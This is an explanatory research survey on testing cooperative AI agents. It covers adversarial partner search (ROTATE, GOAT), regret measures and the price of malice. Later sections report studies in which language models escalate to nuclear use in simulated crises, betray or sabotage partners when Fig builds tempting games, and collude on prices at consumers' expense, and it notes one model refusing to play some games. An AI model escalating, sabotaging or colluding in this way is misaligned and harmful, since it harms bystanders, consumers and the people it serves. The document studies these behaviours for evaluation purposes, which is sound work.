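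Suppose both weights are 4, the evaluated agent is the rigid one, and each interrupted game has as much time left as a full game. After a missed signal, the handshake partner blocks the door and even the best teammate can score only 0, so the agent has no regret and the partner gets no credit for competence. After a correct signal, the partner cooks normally and the best teammate can score 100. If the rigid agent takes over then and scores 90, its regret is 10. The handshake partner's total is 10 + 4 × 0 + 4 × 100 = 410. The partner that passes ingredients over the counter causes a regret of 70 at either kind of moment and always allows a score of 90. Its total is 140 + 4 × 90 + 4 × 90 = 860, so the search now selects this unfamiliar partner over the hostile one.

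Wang and colleagues prove a minimum competence for this version too. If results range from 0 to 100 and Λ is the sum of the two weights, the best result available from the moments that the games pass through is on average at least 100Λ/(Λ + 2). A guarantee of 80 therefore needs a total weight of 8. A partner could still be hostile at a few rare moments, because the guarantee applies only to the average.

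The comparison of objectives used a five-round game in which both players receive the same reward. Each player has two ordinary moves and a sabotage move that lowers the pair's reward by 1 and ends the game. Partners that maximised plain regret chose sabotage with probability near 1 in more than a third of the game's 341 possible situations, while ROTATE's partners almost never chose it in any situation. A competence term that covered only the start of the game helped less. Even with a weight of 5, the average probability of sabotage was 0.21, whereas a weight of λ₁ = 3 was enough to bring it to zero in ROTATE's version.

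Other researchers have proposed a different rule, allowing only partners that are a best response to some teammate. Wang and colleagues point out that neither rule implies the other. A partner can be a best response to one teammate and still turn hostile in situations that teammate never reaches, and a competent partner need not be a best response to anyone.

### How agents trained with ROTATE performed

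Wang and colleagues used difficult partners to train agents, so their main results concern what the agents learned from them. Their algorithm trains a new partner against the current agent, adds it to a store of all earlier partners, trains the agent with partners from the store, and repeats. They then tested the agents with 9 to 13 new, competent partners per task. One task was an apple-collecting game on a grid, and the other five were Overcooked kitchens. The table gives the percentage of apples collected for the first task and the score for the Overcooked tasks, where each dish is worth 20 points. The middle column shows agents that trained with score-minimising partners.

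| Task | ROTATE | Score-minimising partners | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple collecting | 89.5% | 19.0% | 85.8% |
| Cramped Room | 175.1 | 107.9 | 145.2 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 251.7 | 258.6 | 186.2 |
| Counter Circuit | 83.2 | 64.6 | 75.3 |
| Coordination Ring | 115.5 | 77.9 | 111.6 |
| Forced Coordination | 107.0 | 36.3 | 103.5 |

Agents learned little from score-minimising partners in apple collecting and Forced Coordination, where the players depend on each other. But the same kind of training gave the best result in Asymmetric Advantages, where each player has everything needed to make soup in a separate half of the kitchen. A hostile partner there cannot stop the agent from cooking, so the agent can still learn something useful. This suggests that minimising joint welfare is a reasonable test in tasks where the agent's actions matter whatever the partner does.

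ROTATE's lead over the best other method was small in three of the tasks. These tasks also provide weaker evidence than the five-round game that competence needs checking throughout. When Wang and colleagues applied the competence term only at the start, the gap to full ROTATE was smaller on four of the six tasks than with no competence term. Giving the term more weight did not always help. Agents did best after training with intermediate weights in Counter Circuit, while higher weights helped in apple collecting.

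The guarantee applies to a partner that maximises the objective, and training may not find one. In apple collecting, 2 of the 30 generated partners did nothing. A tester should therefore inspect the partners too. Wang and colleagues checked for handshakes by replacing a growing share of the best teammate's moves with random ones. A partner waiting for an exact signal would turn hostile at some point, and the score would drop sharply. In Counter Circuit, the average score instead fell gradually, from 140.6 with no random moves to 136.0 with 20%, 102.3 with 50% and 16.3 with 100%.

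Estimating regret also requires training the best teammate, which takes a lot of compute. If that training falls short, the estimate of V* is too low and so is the estimated regret. Like a trained exploiter, the method can then reveal a weakness in an agent but can't rule one out.

### Partners from a frozen model

Chaudhary and colleagues restrict the partners in a different way with their method, GOAT. They recorded 100,000 games between simulated players that had learned to cooperate, and trained a generative model on the records. The model compresses a player's behaviour into 16 numbers and can turn any 16 numbers into a working partner. They then froze the model and trained an adversary to choose the numbers. The adversary can search for a difficult partner, but it cannot teach one a new handshake because it cannot change how the model turns numbers into behaviour.

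This protection depends on the recorded games. If they contained hostile players, the model could reproduce them, and if they lacked some competent style of play, the search would probably miss it. Freezing the model is also not enough when the adversary looks for the lowest score, as the partner in the corner shows. GOAT therefore maximises regret, which it estimates as the partner's score with a copy of itself minus its score with the evaluated agent. A partner that stands in a corner scores nothing with its copy either, so the adversary gets no reward for choosing it.

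A copy of the partner is easier to obtain than the best possible teammate, but can be a poor substitute. A partner that only chops vegetables might do badly with another chopper and well with a versatile agent. The regret estimated for that partner would then be too low, and could be negative.

In one Overcooked kitchen, agents trained against regret-maximising partners did better with a simulated human player than agents trained against score-minimising ones. Chaudhary and colleagues also ran a trial with 40 people recruited online. Each person played six rounds, one with GOAT's agent and one with each of five others, in random order. In a kitchen with two kinds of soup, GOAT's agent scored 38% higher than the best earlier method. In a simpler kitchen, its score did not differ significantly from two of the others, perhaps because all three were close to the maximum.

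The best earlier method drew partners at random from the same kind of generative model, so the 38% gain is fairly direct evidence that an adversarial search helps. The trial did not include an agent trained with score-minimising partners, so it gives no evidence about regret in particular. The statistical tests are also hard to trust. One reported p-value is below 10⁻¹⁸⁰, which is implausible for 40 independent people, so the analysis probably treated repeated measurements of the same person as independent.

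### Whose regret to measure

Both studies use common-payoff games, in which the agent, the partner and the pair all get the same result. In a mixed-motive game, the tester has to choose whose regret to measure. The table shows regret with a partner that always cooperates in a single round of the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma. Regret here is the gap between the best payoff any agent could produce with this partner and the payoff the evaluated agent produces.

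| Evaluated agent | Regret in the agent's payoff | Regret in joint welfare | Regret in the partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Defects | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Cooperating is a mistake by the agent's own payoff, because it could have taken 5 instead of 3 by defecting, but defecting is the mistake by joint welfare or the partner's payoff. A tester measuring how well the agent cooperates should therefore not use regret in the agent's payoff. Regret in joint welfare is a better measure, although it requires an exchange rate between the players' payoffs. In the renovation example, the provoker and the agent had a joint payoff of −1. If a calmer agent could have reached 8 with the same provoker, the regret would be 9. If no agent could have done better than −1, the regret would be zero and the provoker would be merely a saboteur.

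Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin (2025), in *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents*, measure regret in the partner's payoff and call it altruistic regret. They model an AI assistant's long-term work with the same person as a repeated game in which each player's preferences are private. Their benchmark is the single-round Nash equilibrium that gives the partner the least, chosen from those that no other equilibrium improves on for both players. Altruistic regret is how far the partner's total payoff falls short of what the partner would have received had this equilibrium been played in every round.

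The benchmark can be easy to meet. In the earlier film game, the couple can settle on the wife's favourite, which gives the husband 1, or on his, which gives him 2. If the evaluated agent plays the wife, the benchmark for the husband is 1, so an agent that always insists on her favourite has no altruistic regret as long as he joins her. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, so an agent that always defects against a defector also has no altruistic regret, although mutual cooperation would give each player 3 per round instead of 1.

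Çelikok and colleagues expect outcomes with low regret for the partner to usually be good for the AI agent too. This fails for an agent that always cooperates with a defector. The partner gets 5 per round, 4 more than the benchmark, and the agent gets nothing. Altruistic regret is better for checking whether an agent neglects its partner than whether the two cooperate well.

Çelikok and colleagues also offer a way to exclude some saboteurs when the players don't share a payoff. They call a partner consistent if, whatever the other player does, the partner's average payoff comes close to what it would have earned by always playing its best single action. Without this condition, members of a group could recognise one another by a handshake and punish an outsider for the rest of the interaction after one wrong move. The buyer who refused deliveries out of spite is not consistent, because accepting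 always pays it more. But the condition doesn't suit every game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting always pays more in a single round, so a consistent partner has to defect almost all the time.

They prove that an agent can keep its altruistic regret low with consistent partners that cooperate well among themselves. The agent imitates members of the group for long enough to learn its partner's preferences, then commits to a fixed policy. The partner's best response to that policy is also good for the partner. They did not test this experimentally.

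### The price of malice

Older research on computer networks avoids the question of how to count a hostile player's payoff by leaving it out. Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer (2006), in *When Selfish Meets Evil*, introduced the price of malice, which measures how much worse a system of selfish players performs when some players are malicious. In the form that Gairing uses, only the selfish players' costs count. Let W(b) be their average cost in the worst equilibrium with b malicious players, divided by the lowest average cost that perfect coordination could achieve without malice. The price of malice is then

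W(b) / W(0).

A value of 2 means that malice doubles the inefficiency of the worst equilibrium, and a value below 1 means that malice reduces it.

W(b) and W(0) are each the worst case over a class of games. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Papadimitriou (2008), in *Congestion Games with Malicious Players*, point out that the two worst cases may come from different games, so the ratio need not describe the effect of malice in any one game. They instead measure how quickly delays grow in a single road or data network when a malicious player takes control of a small share of the traffic.

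Moscibroda and colleagues applied their measure to a virus inoculation game, whose rules Meier, Pignolet and colleagues (2011), in *On the Windfall and Price of Friendship*, set out in full. There are n computers in a network, and each owner can install antivirus software at a cost of C or risk a loss of L. A virus then starts at a random computer. If that computer is unprotected, the virus spreads to every unprotected computer that it can reach without passing through a protected one. An unprotected computer in a connected group of k catches the virus whenever it starts in that group, so the owner's expected loss is

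L × k/n.

The risk is worth taking as long as this is no more than C, so in equilibrium no unprotected group is larger than Cn/L. *Cost Sharing in the Aspnes Inoculation Model* (2011) adds the other condition for equilibrium, that no protected owner could save money by going without the software.

In a line of eleven computers with C = 3 and L = 11, an unprotected owner in a group of k expects to lose k, and the largest group in equilibrium is 3. In the worst equilibrium, only computers 4 and 8 have protection, which leaves three groups of three. Every owner pays 3 or expects to lose 3, for a total of 33. Protecting computers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 instead would give the lowest possible total, 21, but the owners can remain at 33 because none of them would save anything by changing only their own choice.

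Suppose the owner of computer 4 is malicious and only pretends to have installed the software. If nobody suspects this, computers 1 to 7 form a single group, and the six ordinary owners in it each expect to lose 7. The total for the ten ordinary owners rises from 30 to 54.

Suppose the owners know that one of them is malicious but not which one, and each prepares for the worst. The groups of three are no longer stable, because an owner in one of them fears being in a group of seven and would rather pay 3 for software. One stable arrangement has software, or apparent software, on computers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The owners of the computers in between fear being in a group of three at most. If the owner of computer 4 is again the pretender, four ordinary owners pay 3 each for software, the owners of computers 3 and 5 expect to lose 3 each, and the other four expect to lose 1 each. The total is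 22, compared with 30 in the worst equilibrium without malice, because fear leads the owners to buy more protection, which also protects their neighbours.

Moscibroda and colleagues found that malicious players can make the outcome worse, or improve it if the selfish players are highly risk-averse. *Towards Network Games with Social Preferences* (2010) calls the improvement a "fear factor". Babaioff and colleagues describe the assumption behind it as extreme, since each selfish player acts as though all the malicious players were attacking that player in particular.

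Malice can raise welfare without such fear, as a simplified version of an example from Babaioff and colleagues shows. Two players face the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, and a malicious third player can inspect them, which takes 3 from the payoff of anyone who defects. Defecting against a cooperator now yields 2 instead of 5, while cooperating still yields 3. Defecting against a defector yields −2, while cooperating yields 0. Both players therefore cooperate and get 6 in total, instead of the 2 they would get without the inspector. In one of Gairing's examples, even a tiny chance of malice eliminates the worst equilibrium, because it makes another route slightly faster on average for each selfish player.

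Meier and colleagues mention a follow-up study that found no such improvement in a simple network-building game. *The Effect of Malice on the Social Optimum in Linear Load Balancing Games* (2009) leaves out the selfish players' reactions and measures how much malice raises the lowest cost that perfect coordination could achieve. This "cost of malice" is the closest of these measures to sabotage, because it counts only the damage that no response could avoid.

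### When other agents adapt to the attacker

An attacker that tries to minimise welfare may not be the one that leaves it lowest, because its malice could lead others to behave in ways that raise welfare. Doubez, Lenzner and Wunderlich (2025), in *Optimal Welfare in Noncooperative Network Formation under Attack*, prove that this can happen. In their game, each agent decides which links to buy and whether to buy immunity. An attacker then strikes one agent. If that agent is vulnerable, the attack destroys it and spreads from each destroyed agent to its vulnerable neighbours. Each survivor gets 1 for every agent it can still reach, including itself, minus what it spent.

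Each agent in a surviving group of k can reach k agents, so the group contributes k² to welfare. An attacker that minimises welfare therefore picks the target that leaves the lowest sum of squares. In one example, striking a connecting agent would leave groups of 7, 2, 8 and 7, with a sum of 166. Striking a cluster elsewhere would leave groups of 11 and 7, with a sum of 170, so the attacker strikes the connecting agent. An agent in the group of 2 can prevent this by buying a link to the cluster. Striking the connecting agent would then leave groups of 9, 8 and 7, with a sum of 194, so the attacker strikes the cluster instead. The agent that bought the link ends up in a group of 11 rather than 2, so it gains if the link costs less than 9, even though the attacker is certain to destroy the agent at the other end.

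Such reactions can make a network very robust. Suppose there are 1,000 agents, and a link and immunity each cost 6. The proofs of Doubez and colleagues imply that, with the welfare-minimising attacker, welfare is at least 980,000 in every equilibrium that has at least one link and one immune agent. They also construct an attacker that follows a different rule. With that attacker, there is an equilibrium in which nine agents form a connected group and the other 991 remain isolated. The attacker destroys one isolated agent, and welfare is

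990 + 81 − 54 = 1,017,

where 54 is the cost of eight links and one agent's immunity.

Neither attack destroys more than one agent in these equilibria. Almost all of the difference comes from the networks the agents build when they know which attacker to expect. The result concerns one possible equilibrium with the second attacker, so agents facing that attacker won't necessarily always do this badly.

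On any given network, the attacker that minimises welfare lowers it at least as much as any other attacker would. When the evaluated agent's policy is frozen, the same is true of a partner that minimises joint welfare. But developers who retrain their agents in response to a known attacker need to repeat the comparison afterwards, and include attackers with other goals.

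## Partners that provoke conflict

A tester who wants to know whether an agent gets into fights has to search for conflict directly rather than for low earnings. Two agents can waste much of what they could have earned without fighting, and some fights lose them little.

### A dispute over a brand name

The game of Chicken shows how conflict differs from a low payoff. Suppose the AI agents of two firms want the same brand name for a new product, and each can claim the name or drop it. If only one claims it, that firm gets 6, and its rival gets 1 because it faces a stronger competitor. If both drop it, they use weaker names and get 2 each. If both claim it, they go to court, which costs each firm 7, and each is equally likely to win. The winner ends up with 6 − 7 = −1 and the loser with 1 − 7 = −6, so each firm's expected payoff is −3.5.

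| | Partner drops the name | Partner claims it |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent drops the name** | 2, 2 | 1, 6 |
| **Agent claims it** | 6, 1 | −3.5, −3.5 |

Joint welfare is 7 when exactly one firm claims the name. It is only 4 when two polite agents both drop the name, although neither has acted against the other. If both agents claim the name, exchange legal threats that reduce each firm's welfare by 1, and then one gives way, joint welfare is 7 − 2 = 5. A search for low joint welfare would therefore pick the polite partner instead of the threatening one that a search for conflict would pick.

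Winning in court doesn't show that an agent was right to enter the dispute either, because that depends on what it could have known about its partner beforehand. The firm that wins gets −1, when it could have had 1 by dropping the name. If the partner claims the name with probability r, an agent that is certain to win expects 6 − 7r from claiming and 2 − r from dropping, so it should drop the name once r exceeds 2/3. If the agent has only an even chance of winning, the threshold falls to 8/17, or about 47%.

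### What testers can measure

A lawsuit counts equally towards the probability of conflict whether the agent or its partner started it. To distinguish the two cases, a tester has to record who acted first. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) does this for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by measuring how often a player opens with cooperation, defects unprovoked, and forgives or retaliates in the round after an opponent defects.

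A single response can be out of proportion only in a game that allows larger and smaller responses. With only two actions, an agent can either forgive a defection or answer it in kind. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes a game in which two sellers choose how much to produce, and each seller's output lowers the price for both. Both sellers do well at 3.75 units each. In round six, the experimenters forced the opponent's output up to 5.625, and the language-model agent raised its own to 5. In round seven, they cut the opponent's output to 2.5, and the agent went back to 3.75.

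The agent's response looks proportionate. The paper's formula for marginal profit implies that a seller producing x against a rival producing y earns x(15 − x − y). The opponent would have earned 28.1 by cooperating and 31.6 by overproducing if the agent had not reacted. The agent's response cut the opponent's profit to 24.6, which made the betrayal unprofitable, although the agent still produced less than its opponent. The agent also took the first opportunity to end the conflict. The evidence is a single episode, but other testers could easily repeat the design.

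Threats need a different test. In the naming dispute, the agent might threaten to sue if its partner claims the name. If the partner claims it anyway, suing leaves the agent 4.5 worse off on average than not suing (−3.5 instead of 1). Carrying out the threat can still make sense if it persuades later rivals to back down, since the agent gets 6 instead of 1 whenever a rival does. To find out whether an agent carries out threats that no longer serve it, a tester should provoke it in a final round that no future partner will hear about.

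All these measures should be based on what the agent does, because its words can be misleading. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), language models played a social dilemma in which they could also apologise and offer compensation. Just after losing out in a one-sided outcome, Mistral defected in 59 of 60 trials, Gemini in 39, Claude in 28 and GPT-5.5 in 2. Some agents used the language of trust and mutual benefit to recommend defection. The experiment can't show whether they were trying to persuade their opponents or had misread the payoffs, so a tester should check that a model understands the game before calling its defection revenge.

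### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Much of the alarm about AI and escalation in 2026 came from a single experiment in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

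At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time, and 18% of the time when the action had crossed the threshold of tactical use.

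The separate announcements also let Payne compare threats with actions. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at middle levels it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. GPT-5.2's behaviour varied most with the situation. On an escalation scale that ends at 1,000, its typical peak was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not account for the whole difference.

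It is harder to say whether the models were disposed to fight or were just playing well. Under the rules, the side that takes the more escalatory action gains territory from the other in proportion to the gap between their actions, and a big enough lead wins the game. A player that wanted only to win would also avoid concessions, so the eight unused options are weak evidence of belligerence. The games also barely tested whether a model would accept a way out, because no opponent offered a concession. A scripted opponent that withdrew halfway through would test this directly.

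The simulation also included accidents, which replaced some nuclear-level actions with more severe ones. A LessWrong critique, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that accidents could only escalate a crisis and that 46 occurred. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war, but in two of them GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action and an accident escalated it. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. The critique adds that even the most aggressive model used tactical nuclear weapons or worse in at most 11% of its actions. The 95% figure is much higher because it counts every game in which either side used them at least once.

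Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that models escalate because the available writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than backing down. They regard such games as evidence about language models, not about how human leaders would behave. Their explanation is plausible but untested. Even if it is correct, a model's tendency to escalate still matters if someone uses the model for advice in a crisis.

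### The Greenland game

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) tested whether the description of a dispute can set off a conflict, as a partner's behaviour can. Eight language models took the roles of the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in a dispute over American attempts to acquire Greenland. Every player chose one of eight actions in each of five rounds. Four of the actions counted as escalation: military posturing, economic pressure, aggressive rhetoric and threatening to leave an alliance.

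In the English-language games, players escalated in 10.7% of their choices when the prompt used a neutral description. The rate rose to 28.6% when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility, and was 10.9% when it stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination. All eight models escalated more under the coercion framing. The increases ranged from 0.015 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 0.183 for Kimi K2.6, apparently on an index that combines escalation with lying and breaking norms.

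These rates pool all six roles. If the United States threatens Denmark and Denmark sends ships to defend Greenland, both actions count as escalation. The increase could come from models that became more aggressive, from models that resisted aggression, or from a few early threats that provoked the other models. A tester could tell these apart by scripting five of the roles and varying the framing only for the model in the sixth.

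The archive also contains games in which a stand-in program produced the moves instead of a real model. Adl and Williams limited their main analysis to English because none of the Danish or Chinese games were confirmed as real. But their counts imply that the English sample still contains 387 games, or 15%, that they classed as fake or uncertain. These games are probably too few to explain an increase from 10.7% to 28.6%, but they make the small change for Claude less certain.

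In some games, Adl and Williams instructed Russia to act as a spoiler that benefits from division within NATO. Contrary to their expectations, players escalated less in these games (16.1%) than in games without the spoiler (22.2%). Adl and Williams suggest that an obvious troublemaker may have encouraged the others to show restraint. If so, the partner that tries hardest to cause conflict may not cause the most, so a tester has to measure how much conflict a partner causes instead of relying on its instructions.

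A single answer is a poor guide to how a model tends to behave. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 76 escalation scenarios, with different countries in the decision-maker's role, and asked every question five times with the options in random order. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the questions. The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers, and seven of the eight chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Telling the models that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a nuclear strike as an option raised the rate of nuclear recommendations for three of them.

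### Fig: building opponents to elicit a behaviour

The models in Payne's games and the Greenland game faced whatever behaviour the other models happened to produce. *Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) instead describes a system that builds a situation around a behaviour the tester names in ordinary language. Fig picks a suitable game from a catalogue of 135, or invents one, and changes its rules, the evaluated agent's instructions or the opponents to make that behaviour tempting.

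To test for retaliation, for example, Fig can build an opponent that cooperates for several rounds and then defects. If the evaluated agent defects first, the planned provocation never happens, so the tester can tell an agent that starts a conflict from one that retaliates. A program triggers the defection, and a language model handles the opponent's other moves and conversation. Human reviewers judged 29 of 30 episodes realistic with this method, compared with 13 of 30 when a script controlled everything the opponent did. Realism matters because an agent may treat an obviously scripted opponent as a puzzle rather than a partner.

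Gu and colleagues tried Fig with six behaviours and five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.7. They left out Claude because it refused to play some of the games. Betrayal meant breaking a cooperative arrangement when this was advantageous. Sabotage meant deliberately hindering another agent. This is broader than the partner behaviour described earlier, which ruins the result whatever the agent does. For some scenarios, they could also run a matched control, which was the same game without the change designed to elicit the behaviour. The last two columns compare the scenarios that had such controls.

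| Behaviour | Attempted in | Scenarios with a control | Increase over control (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betrayal | 49.7% of episodes | 8 | 9.4 | −15.2 to 31.9 |
| Sabotage | 43.1% of episodes | 10 | 16.0 | 2.0 to 32.0 |
| Average of all six behaviours | 45.2% of episodes | 60 | 10.9 | 4.2 to 18.1 |

The models attempted betrayal in about half of the episodes, but this figure is weak evidence about the effect of Fig's changes. Where a comparison was possible, the average increase across the six behaviours was 10.9 percentage points. The interval for the increase in betrayal includes zero, so the models may have been just as ready to betray their partners in the original games. The evidence for an increase in sabotage is stronger, though it comes from only ten scenarios.

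The increase also cannot be attributed to the opponents alone, because nearly all the scenarios taken from the catalogue combined several kinds of change. The instruction to "play to win the game" is a further difficulty, since blocking a rival may be ordinary good play in a competitive game. Fig states the norms at the start of each game to avoid this problem, but reviewers still found some scenarios ambiguous.

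### The entrapment objection

In law, entrapment means inducing someone to commit an offence that they would not otherwise have committed. A developer whose agent fails a test with a provocative partner could make a similar complaint. The argument has two premises:

1. Any agent that is willing to defend itself can be provoked.
2. Punishment can sustain cooperation, so a willingness to punish can be a good thing.

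Retaliating when provoked is therefore not necessarily a sign of a bad disposition. Training agents never to retaliate might even let anyone exploit them.

The first premise is true almost by definition, because an agent that put up with every possible loss would not be willing to defend itself. An unlimited search for the partner with the highest conflict probability will therefore succeed against every agent except a complete pacifist. Such a search is as uninformative as testing cooks by pairing them with someone who blocks the kitchen door. But the premise doesn't imply that every agent willing to defend itself reacts to small slights, or reacts to them violently.

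The second premise is true of some agents and not others. In Welfare Diplomacy, peace depended on the players' readiness to retaliate together, and a selfish learner in the coin game started to cooperate when its partner punished greed. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) studies a ten-round game in which four players contribute to a common fund. The option to punish one another helps human groups keep up their contributions, but it had no such benefit among language-model agents of any size tested. Some of the agents punished the most generous contributor from the first round, which neither self-defence nor an effort to maintain cooperation can explain.

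The conclusion follows, but it establishes only that a provoked attack isn't enough to show that an agent is at fault. It leaves open what other evidence would be enough. Matched controls can supply some of that evidence, because if an agent attacks as often without the provocation as with it, the provocation doesn't excuse the attacks. A tester can also vary how much reason the agent has to use force.

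*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) did this with a single decision. A language model advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest over a resource, after nine scripted rounds of escalation. The opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, so a launch always won the contest. In different versions of the scenario, the country was losing badly, level with its opponent, or already certain to win. The table shows how often four of the nine models recommended a launch in English, with 30 runs per figure.

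| Model | Losing badly | Level | Certain to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A tester who looked only at the first column would find little difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The other two columns show that Claude launched only when it would otherwise lose, while GPT-5.2 launched even when it had nothing to gain. This doesn't make Claude's launches acceptable, since it faced losing a contest over a resource rather than destruction. The prompt also told the models that their leaders expected them to win, and it did not mention civilians.

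Language also affected the results. When Touchent gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same scenarios in Japanese, its launch rate fell from 93% to 17% when the sides were evenly matched and from 40% to 0% when it was certain to win. A control therefore has to match the test in language and wording, and a tester should run several versions of each before describing the result as a disposition.

A reliable measure of how readily an agent punishes doesn't settle whether that readiness is good or bad. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists punitiveness among the tendencies that can promote cooperation or conflict depending on the context. The games above illustrate both. Suppose an agent in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma faces a partner that always defects, and a single round of punishment would persuade the partner to cooperate from then on. Punishing lowers the pair's total from 5 to 2 for one round,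 then raises it from 5 to 6 in every later round. The pair recovers its loss after three more rounds and is ahead from the fourth onwards.

In the dispute over the brand name, suing a rival can also pay off for the agent, because one later dispute in which the rival backs down makes up for the 4.5 the agent lost. But the two firms together get 7 whichever of them ends up with the name, so they never recover the 14 they spend in court. An agent that punishes equally readily in both games will look like a good partner in the first and a quarrelsome one in the second, so a tester should provoke it in both.

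## Partners that lead the agent to harm bystanders

Some partners lead the agent to harm people outside the interaction, whereas two firms that go to court over a brand name bear most of the cost themselves. Partners can cause this harm in three ways. In collusion, the agent and its partner both gain at a bystander's expense, as the two building firms did when they left out the homeowner's waterproofing. A partner can also use the agent as an instrument, by tricking it into doing harm or instructing it to, and the agent need not gain anything. Finally, a fight between the agent and its partner can harm people who have no part in it.

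### A market with two firms

Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make, and the price is 12 minus the total number of units they sell. The evaluated agent sets one firm's output and its partner sets the other's. Consumers only decide whether to buy at the going price, so they count as bystanders. Their consumer surplus is the most they would have paid minus what they do pay. If the firms sell Q units, the price is 12 − Q. The keenest buyer would have paid 12 and so gains Q, and the gain falls steadily to zero for the last buyer, so the surplus is the area of a triangle, Q²/2.

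The agent makes 4 units by default, but it agrees to any joint cut in output that raises both firms' profits.

| Partner | Agent's output | Partner's output | Price | Agent's profit | Partner's profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary competitor | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Cartel member | 3 | 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Flooder | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 72 |

With the ordinary competitor, each firm's output is a best response to the other's. The flooder is the worst partner for the agent, but consumers do best with it because they get the product for free. The cartel member is the best partner for the agent and the worst for consumers. Compared with ordinary competition, the cartel gives the two firms 4 more in total and leaves consumers 14 worse off. As in the renovation example, a search for a low agent payoff or low joint welfare would rank the cartel member last.

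The cartel would not last if the firms met only once. The best response to an output of 3 is 4.5, which earns 20.25 instead of 18. In a repeated market, each firm can threaten to go back to 4 units for good if the other cheats. Let δ be the weight a firm gives to the next round's profit relative to this round's. Keeping to the cartel is worthwhile if

18/(1 − δ) ≥ 20.25 + 16δ/(1 − δ), that is, if δ ≥ 9/17, or about 0.53.

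The same readiness to punish that kept the peace in Welfare Diplomacy also holds a cartel together. A tester can't learn whether the agent would join a cartel by pairing it with a partner that always undercuts it, so the partner needs to be patient and keep its side of the bargain.

The market can also illustrate the other two routes. Suppose a deceiver tells the agent that demand has collapsed, and the agent cuts its output to 2. The deceiver's best response is to make 5, which brings the price to 5. The deceiver then earns 25, the agent earns 10, and consumer surplus falls to 24.5. The agent has harmed both consumers and itself. A search for a low agent payoff would detect this partner but still select the flooder.

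When firms fight, the effect on consumers depends on how they fight. Consumers gain from a price war. But suppose that each firm makes 4 units and destroys 2 of the other's. Each then sells 2 units at a price of 8 and earns 16, the same as in peacetime, while consumer surplus falls from 32 to 8. Because the fight changes neither the agent's payoff nor joint welfare, the tester has to measure the effect on consumers.

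### Price collusion between language models

Experiments on price collusion between language models began with *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024). Two GPT-4 agents each set a price in 300 successive rounds. They saw both agents' past prices and their own sales and profit, but they didn't know the demand formula and couldn't message each other. Their instructions came in two versions, neither of which mentioned collusion. Both versions told the agents to maximise long-run profit, but one added that they should not undermine profitability, and the other added that undercutting a competitor usually leads to more sales.

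The competitive price in this market (the equilibrium price of a single round) is 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92. Over the last 50 rounds, agents with the undercutting version charged 1.69 on average. Agents with the profitability version charged substantially more, sometimes more than the monopolist would. When Fish and colleagues repeated the profitability version with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79 and the average profit per firm was 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly.

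For the demand model they use, the standard formula for consumer surplus when both firms charge p is

25 · ln(1 + 2e^(4(2 − p))).

Consumer surplus is about 71.5 at the competitive price and 32.7 at the monopoly price. Moving from the competitive price to the monopoly price would therefore cost consumers 38.8 and give the two firms a combined 22.9. GPT-5.2's average price was a little more than two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

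The agents set high prices partly because they feared a price war. They wrote plans for themselves after each round, and nearly all the sentences that mentioned a price war were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected behaviour, the researchers reset the game to an earlier round and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set a substantially higher price than it had the first time, which is good evidence that the worry raised prices. A tester who looked only for agents that start fights would approve of an agent that never starts a price war, even though consumers pay higher prices as a result.

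Agents might also set high prices because they fail to find the competitive price. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. The agents came within 5% of the theoretical price in a single-round game, and pairs instructed to be short-sighted stayed at the competitive level in repeated play. Prices rose when both agents were instructed to be patient, as cartel theory predicts.

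| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more market data than the other | 7% |
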